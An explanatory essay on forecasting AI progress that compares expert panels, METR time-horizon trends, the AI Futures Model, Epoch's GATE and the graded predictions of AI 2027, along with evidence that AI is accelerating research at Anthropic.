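The largest misses concerned unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

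Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September solution is correct, Todd's forecast of 7 percent has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the LEAP experts' forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16. The comparison is biased in the experts' favor because their forecast covered 13 more years and counted substantial help as well as full solutions.

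Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate for this question, because AI had not yet solved any Millennium Prize Problem. The FrontierMath benchmark was the nearest substitute, but Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In mathematics, forecasters who discounted benchmark scores because of the common warning that high scores exaggerate what AI can do were badly wrong.

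### Choosing a trend

Much of the disagreement about time horizons came from whether to extrapolate a long trend or a recent one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The choice trades bias against variance. A long trend averages out luck but is biased if the pace has changed, while a recent trend is less biased but rests on few models. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that progress might be accelerating, and calculated that if the faster trend held, AI could complete one-month tasks in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it included only seven leading models.

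Many forecasters chose estimates between those implied by the long-term trend and the faster recent one. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, calculated that the long-term trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because of the recent trend, with a range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original median, but it used new, harder tasks, so it's not clear whether her original forecast was right.

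Forecasters may also be tempted to expect a trend that has recently sped up to slow down again. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR estimated a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year, so there was little sign of a slowdown by then.

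Percentage scores need a different kind of extrapolation, because they can't exceed 100. Suppose the odds that a model solves a typical problem, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), double every six months. Starting from 2 percent, its score will then be

4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84 and 91 percent.

A forecaster who expects the last gain in points to repeat will predict 6 percent after a rise from 2 to 4 percent, which is too low, and 87 percent after a rise from 57 to 72 percent, which is too high. Todd says he made the first mistake in his earlier forecasts by treating a rise from 10 to 12 percent as equal to one from 2 to 4 percent, when a rise from 10 to 20 percent would have been a better match.

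The forecasts of SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some respondents had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of such a curve, but a forecast of 88 percent required the odds of success to nearly triple in a year, and they rose by only about two thirds. The benchmark's ceiling may also have been close to the forecast, since the models Epoch AI had tried had solved 87 percent of the problems between them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the scenario *AI 2027* was also too high, predicting 85 percent by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5 percent.

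### When the pace itself changes

Extrapolating even an accurate recent trend will underestimate future progress if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes seven months, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 hours | 9 hours |
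| 50 | about 140 hours | about 3,800 hours |

After 20 months, measurement error could easily hide the difference. By 50 months the second forecast is 27 times the first, and after 70 months it becomes infinite. An infinite horizon only means that a model has at least an even chance of completing tasks of any length, so the forecast is less absurd than it sounds. But it shows how much a long-range forecast can depend on a curve that is barely visible in the data.

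AI now helps to build its successors, which is a specific reason to expect acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that AI probably already speeds up Anthropic's progress substantially. Other changes, such as a shortage of computing power, could slow the trend. A line through past horizons combines all these influences and can't show what would happen if one of them changed. As with World3's growth curves, a good fit to the past does little to help predict when the pace will change.

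### From a time horizon to automated work

METR's chart shows how fast AI time horizons are growing on a defined set of tasks. To forecast when AI will automate a job, a forecaster also has to decide what time horizon the job requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that this required an 80 percent time horizon of three years. He cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, a judgement he could not have drawn from any trend line.

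If horizons double every four months, lowering the required horizon from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3). Fast growth therefore limits the error from choosing the wrong threshold, as long as task length is what separates AI from the engineers. If AI instead lacks an ability such as knowing which project to start, a longer horizon on METR's tasks might not provide it.

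METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work in any job. Its tasks are mostly about software, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR also compares models with people who are new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that, on problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

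*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons, which are converted from an index of other benchmark scores rather than measured directly by METR, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the companies measure task length by the time their experienced staff would need, the contractors' slower pace could account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 unexplained.

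If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, and both doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by a constant delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company are too few to show whether this will continue. If it does, the delay will keep growing, and the benchmark's doubling time will be a poor guide to the pace of automation.

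Effects on the economy are even further removed. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The same people underestimated benchmark scores and revenue. A company can spend heavily on AI before it reorganises its work, and savings in one task may not raise output if another task limits it. Forecasting employment would require knowing which tasks employers hand over to AI, whether cheaper work increases demand for it, and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. METR's tasks don't measure any of these, so a precise doubling time would not be enough to forecast employment.

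## Forecasting AI progress with scenarios and models of the whole process

To forecast what would happen if chips ran short or AI took over more of the research, a forecaster has to model chip supply and research automation separately, and include how better AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has built several models of this kind and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It also publishes its mistakes, which makes its approach unusually easy to check.

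### From chips to research judgement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the main inputs to AI research, computing power and people. Companies use some of their computing power to train new models and some to run experiments. Successful experiments make the software more efficient, so the same chips can train a better model. Effective compute combines the two effects:

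effective compute = training compute × software efficiency.

If a company trains with four times as much computing power as a year earlier and its software is three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

The first stage of the model forecasts when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It extrapolates METR's time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time, so a chip shortage makes the forecast date later and faster research makes it earlier. The forecaster still has to choose the shape of the curve, so the forecast at this stage is hardly more certain than the trend lines it replaces. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the model forecast full automation of coding in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, and in 2034 if every doubling was equally hard.

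Automating coding can speed up research only to a limit. If an experiment takes four days to program and six days to run on the available chips, instant programming would cut the total from ten days to six, but could not cut it further. The second stage therefore tracks what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. A researcher who gets a useful result from one experiment in five, instead of one in twenty, gets four times as many useful results from the same chips. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

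After that, AI does all the research on improving AI. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until the company gets more chips. Only some of the parameters are based on data. The project calls the others "intuitive guesses" and runs the model many times with different values to see how much they affect the results.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

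The project uses "uplift" for the factor by which AI speeds up software research. Each time the uplift doubles, research by definition goes twice as fast. But the easiest ideas are gone by then, so the next doubling needs more research than the last one did. If it needs *h* times as much, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *h* ÷ 2.

The loop accelerates if *h* is below 2 and fades if *h* is above 2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

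| Extra research needed, *h* | Each doubling takes | Five doublings (32-fold uplift) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold uplift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 20% longer than the last | 45 months | 156 months |
| 2.0 | the same time | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.4 | 30% less than the last | 17 months | 19 months |

In the top row, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. In the bottom row, any number of doublings takes less than 20 months in total, and the doublings continue until something not included in the calculation stops them.

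The top and bottom rows correspond to two of the project's estimates. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of progress. The uncertainty is very wide. Doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and 17 percent were at least as explosive as *AI 2027*. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. There was no long record of that at the time, so the modellers looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

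Outside inputs can also make a fading loop speed up again. If *h* is 2.4 but new chips make research another 30 percent faster during each doubling, the ratio becomes 2.4 ÷ (2 × 1.3), or 0.92, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Whether AI progress accelerates may therefore depend on how fast a company can buy chips, which depends on money from its investors and customers.

### Adding investment and the economy

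The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power as given, while Epoch AI's GATE (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, models it as a result of investment. In GATE, AI takes over a growing share of the economy's tasks as effective compute rises. Automation increases output, and people invest part of the extra output in chips and AI research, which leads to further automation. GATE also makes very rapid investment more expensive, since nobody can build ten years' worth of chip factories in one year at the usual price.

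A simple version of the economic part shows why the last few tasks to be automated matter so much. Suppose every product needs equal amounts of work on all tasks, and AI does a share *a* of them at almost no cost. Workers can concentrate on the rest, and output per worker rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Automating 10 percent of tasks raises output by only 11 percent. Automating half doubles it, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. A forecaster could watch such an economy for years, see hardly any effect, and learn little about how close explosive growth was.

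GATE follows an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson in using the human brain as a guide to how much effective compute full automation would need. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally put human-level AI in 2040, but chips and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. Updating the model's inputs, without changing its equations, moved the date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

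GATE covers the economy, but it doesn't claim to describe well what happens once AI does all AI research, which is the part the AI Futures Model describes in most detail. The AI Futures Model omits chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Simulations by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within three years. He used his judgement to raise this to 60 percent, largely because of the omitted parts.

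### A curve that hardly depended on the data

The timelines model that the project published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 was cruder. That June, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of it. One of the main targets was the model's assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last.

Suppose the next doubling of AI's time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 33 months and twenty take 44. Ten doublings multiply the time horizon by about 1,000, so if the current horizon were a thousand times shorter, a forecast that needed ten doublings would need twenty, but its date would be only 11 months later. If every doubling took five months, the date would be 50 months later. So even when a model seems to be based on measured time horizons, the date it gives can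 depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

A partial answer is that an AI with a horizon a thousand times shorter would be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve, so it's somewhat artificial to change the starting horizon without changing the current doubling time. The AI Futures Project also defends the curve's general shape. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and a curve whose doublings all take the same time never reaches that point. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

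titotal also found that a widely shared graph of time horizons did not show what the model produced. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged the error, and it affects how well the forecast appears to have done. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. People who had seen only the graph would think the project had been much too bullish about time horizons, and people who ran the model would think it had been about right.

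The project found further faults when it rebuilt the model. The old version assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which ignores that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. It had a bug in the way it filled in the speed-up between present-day AI and a superhuman coder, and it left out the chips needed for experiments. With median settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

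| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | about 1 year |
| Including chips for experiments | about 1 year |

The project wrote that these modelling improvements had changed its views more than the new evidence had. The range given by the April forecast's simulations was much too narrow, because varying a model's parameters doesn't reveal a mistake in its equations.

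### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario describes AI's development month by month from 2025 to 2027, with numbers that anyone can check later. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Something predicted to take six months that took twelve would count as 50 percent. On quantitative measures, the project put progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, preliminary analysis of newer data suggested about 75 percent.

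| Category | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | Behind: $500 billion in October, against a prediction of June |
| Coding benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | On pace with the model, behind the published graph |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
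| Speed-up of software research by AI | Behind |

OpenAI's valuation shows how the grading works. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April. The scenario predicted a rise to $500 billion in two months, but it took six, so the valuation grew at a third of the predicted pace.

The overall figure of 65 percent is an average over categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84. The authors preferred the lower figure, which is evidence against bias in their own favour, at least here. They had more freedom in grading the prose predictions. For example, the scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors didn't see especially heavy use through those programs, but they judged the prediction right in spirit because agents worked more independently. An outside grader might have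 marked it as a miss.

Expert panels mostly made the opposite error, expecting slower progress than occurred in 2026. On several measures, the actual results fell between the panels' forecasts and the scenario's. The scenario was clearly more accurate on 2025 revenue, which respondents to the AI 2025 survey underestimated by almost half. The scenario's and the respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench were both too high.

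*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of them, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

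The most likely year for an event can come well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 10 percent chance in 2026, 22 percent in 2027, 16 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 40 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent.

If a scenario puts a milestone 24 months away but its author's median forecast is 36 months, the author expects about 67 percent of the scenario's pace. Progress at 65 percent of that pace would then nearly match the author's forecast, even though it fell well short of the scenario. Grading the authors as forecasters would require scoring the probabilities they gave rather than the scenario.

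Like the panels' forecasts, the graded numbers are also not independent of one another. The comparison is decent evidence that the authors understood which way things were heading in 2025 and roughly how fast. It is much weaker evidence about the events of 2027, when AI takes over research in the scenario, because those depend on the strength of a feedback loop that had barely started to operate.

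### How much AI speeds up AI research

Better evidence about the loop arrived in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

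If this is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, and more chips are the other. If each normally supplies half of the growth and the growth in chips doesn't change, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
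2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up has to be larger still. Cotra settles on about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

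Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50 percent. He uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

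For software to improve three times as fast, labour has to speed up by a factor of 7.4 with no extra chips, or by a factor of 4.2 if the company also doubles its experiment compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is a separate quantity and could still help explain it.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI is still an indirect cause. But the distinction matters for a forecast because a company can put a better model to work throughout its research within days, while adding chips takes money, factories and electricity. An acceleration that relies on chips is therefore easier to slow down.

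The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The evidence for a lasting change comes largely from unreleased models. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the variable that matters most.

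### A result the model had nearly ruled out

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI sped up coders by a factor of 2, and that the amount by which this factor exceeded 1 doubled every five months. Full automation would require a factor of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months and end in May 2028.

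The project's methods gave similar dates, which its authors found somewhat encouraging. The same people had chosen the parameters for all of them, however, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. The authors' overall medians for full automation of coding had been moving earlier all year, as the August figures and those of Kokotajlo and colleagues from April show:

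| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Two people who share a model still made forecasts that differed by more than two years. Their 90th-percentile dates were four decades apart, at April 2030 and October 2070.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's estimate as implying that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to take 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the project's model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent.

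Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

How badly the model failed depends on which reading of the evidence one accepts, because METR's figure is also an estimate and not an observed outcome:

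| Total acceleration | Share due to AI | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.74 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.31 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.18 |

Greenblatt's forecast was fine if the lower readings are right. METR saw the redacted evidence and still chose a figure near the top row, which is a good reason to give that row more weight than the others.

If it is correct, the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the February grading, the speed-up had been behind the scenario's pace. The change that most delayed the rebuilt model's forecast had also been a cut to the speed-up from early automation. The December model corrected real mistakes but was apparently less accurate on this variable, which can happen when a model's errors had been cancelling each other out. The authors looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusions.

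### Filtering the simulations

To make new forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher quickly, Lifland and colleagues reused the old model's simulations, which had different parameter values. They kept only those that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at what happened next. They also extrapolated several simple trends.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
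| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

The model's date is earlier partly because it includes the feedback loop, in which each advance speeds up the next, while the taste extrapolation deliberately leaves out any further acceleration. The surviving simulations also started from a higher level of research taste. But choosing what to extrapolate mattered at least as much as including the feedback, since the simple methods differ from one another by up to a year, and the filtered model and the taste extrapolation differ by five to seven months.

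Suppose a modeller runs 10,000 simulations, 9,000 with a weak loop and 1,000 with a strong one. If 1 percent of the weak-loop runs and 25 percent of the strong-loop runs match the new data, filtering leaves 90 weak-loop runs and 250 strong-loop runs. The probability of a strong loop therefore rises from 10 to 74 percent. This is a sound way to learn from data if one of the simulations is roughly right.

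The method can't allow for an explanation that none of the simulations includes. If Anthropic's acceleration came largely from an unusual increase in chips for experiments, and no simulation had such an increase, the filter would still keep the strong-loop runs and forecast an explosion. When data are this unlikely under a model, its equations become more suspect, but filtering changes only the parameters. As with the refitted World3, the surviving parameters may match the data because they compensate for an error elsewhere.

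The surviving simulations have other implications that can be checked. In the median case, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The AI models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's tests, which gives some reason to doubt this but far from refutes it, since designing evaluations isn't the same as choosing experiments. A direct test of research taste would be better evidence about the February date than further simulations.

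As another check, Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The forecast moved later, because rising from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than most of the surviving simulations had shown. Since one additional estimate changed the result, February is probably best treated as a rough figure.

The authors did not adopt it as their own forecast. They concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development was deliberately and substantially slowed, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second claim is easier to test because the first depends on a hypothetical choice, whether a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. A company may keep its researchers for legal or safety reasons even after they stop contributing much.

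### Does slow adoption limit the loop?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a rapid takeoff. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They think adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years. Rules and the risk of accidents slow adoption further in fields such as medicine.

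This is a strong objection to forecasting the economy from AI's abilities, and so to a model like GATE, in which automation has to spread through the economy before output can pay for more chips. The objection is weaker against the AI Futures Model, because the research loop needs adoption in only one company. Anthropic's employees build the tools they use, can check much of the output automatically, and have a strong incentive to change how they work. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though most of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

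The evidence from customers is mixed. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That is very fast for a new kind of business software. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Yet AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

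The rising growth rate does not show that adoption is accelerating at every company. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose OpenAI starts with 80 percent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 20 percent and grows tenfold. The total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. Once Anthropic earns most of the revenue, this effect will largely disappear. If the total then keeps growing tenfold a year, customers will pay for many more of the chips that the research loop needs, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy will limit the loop less.
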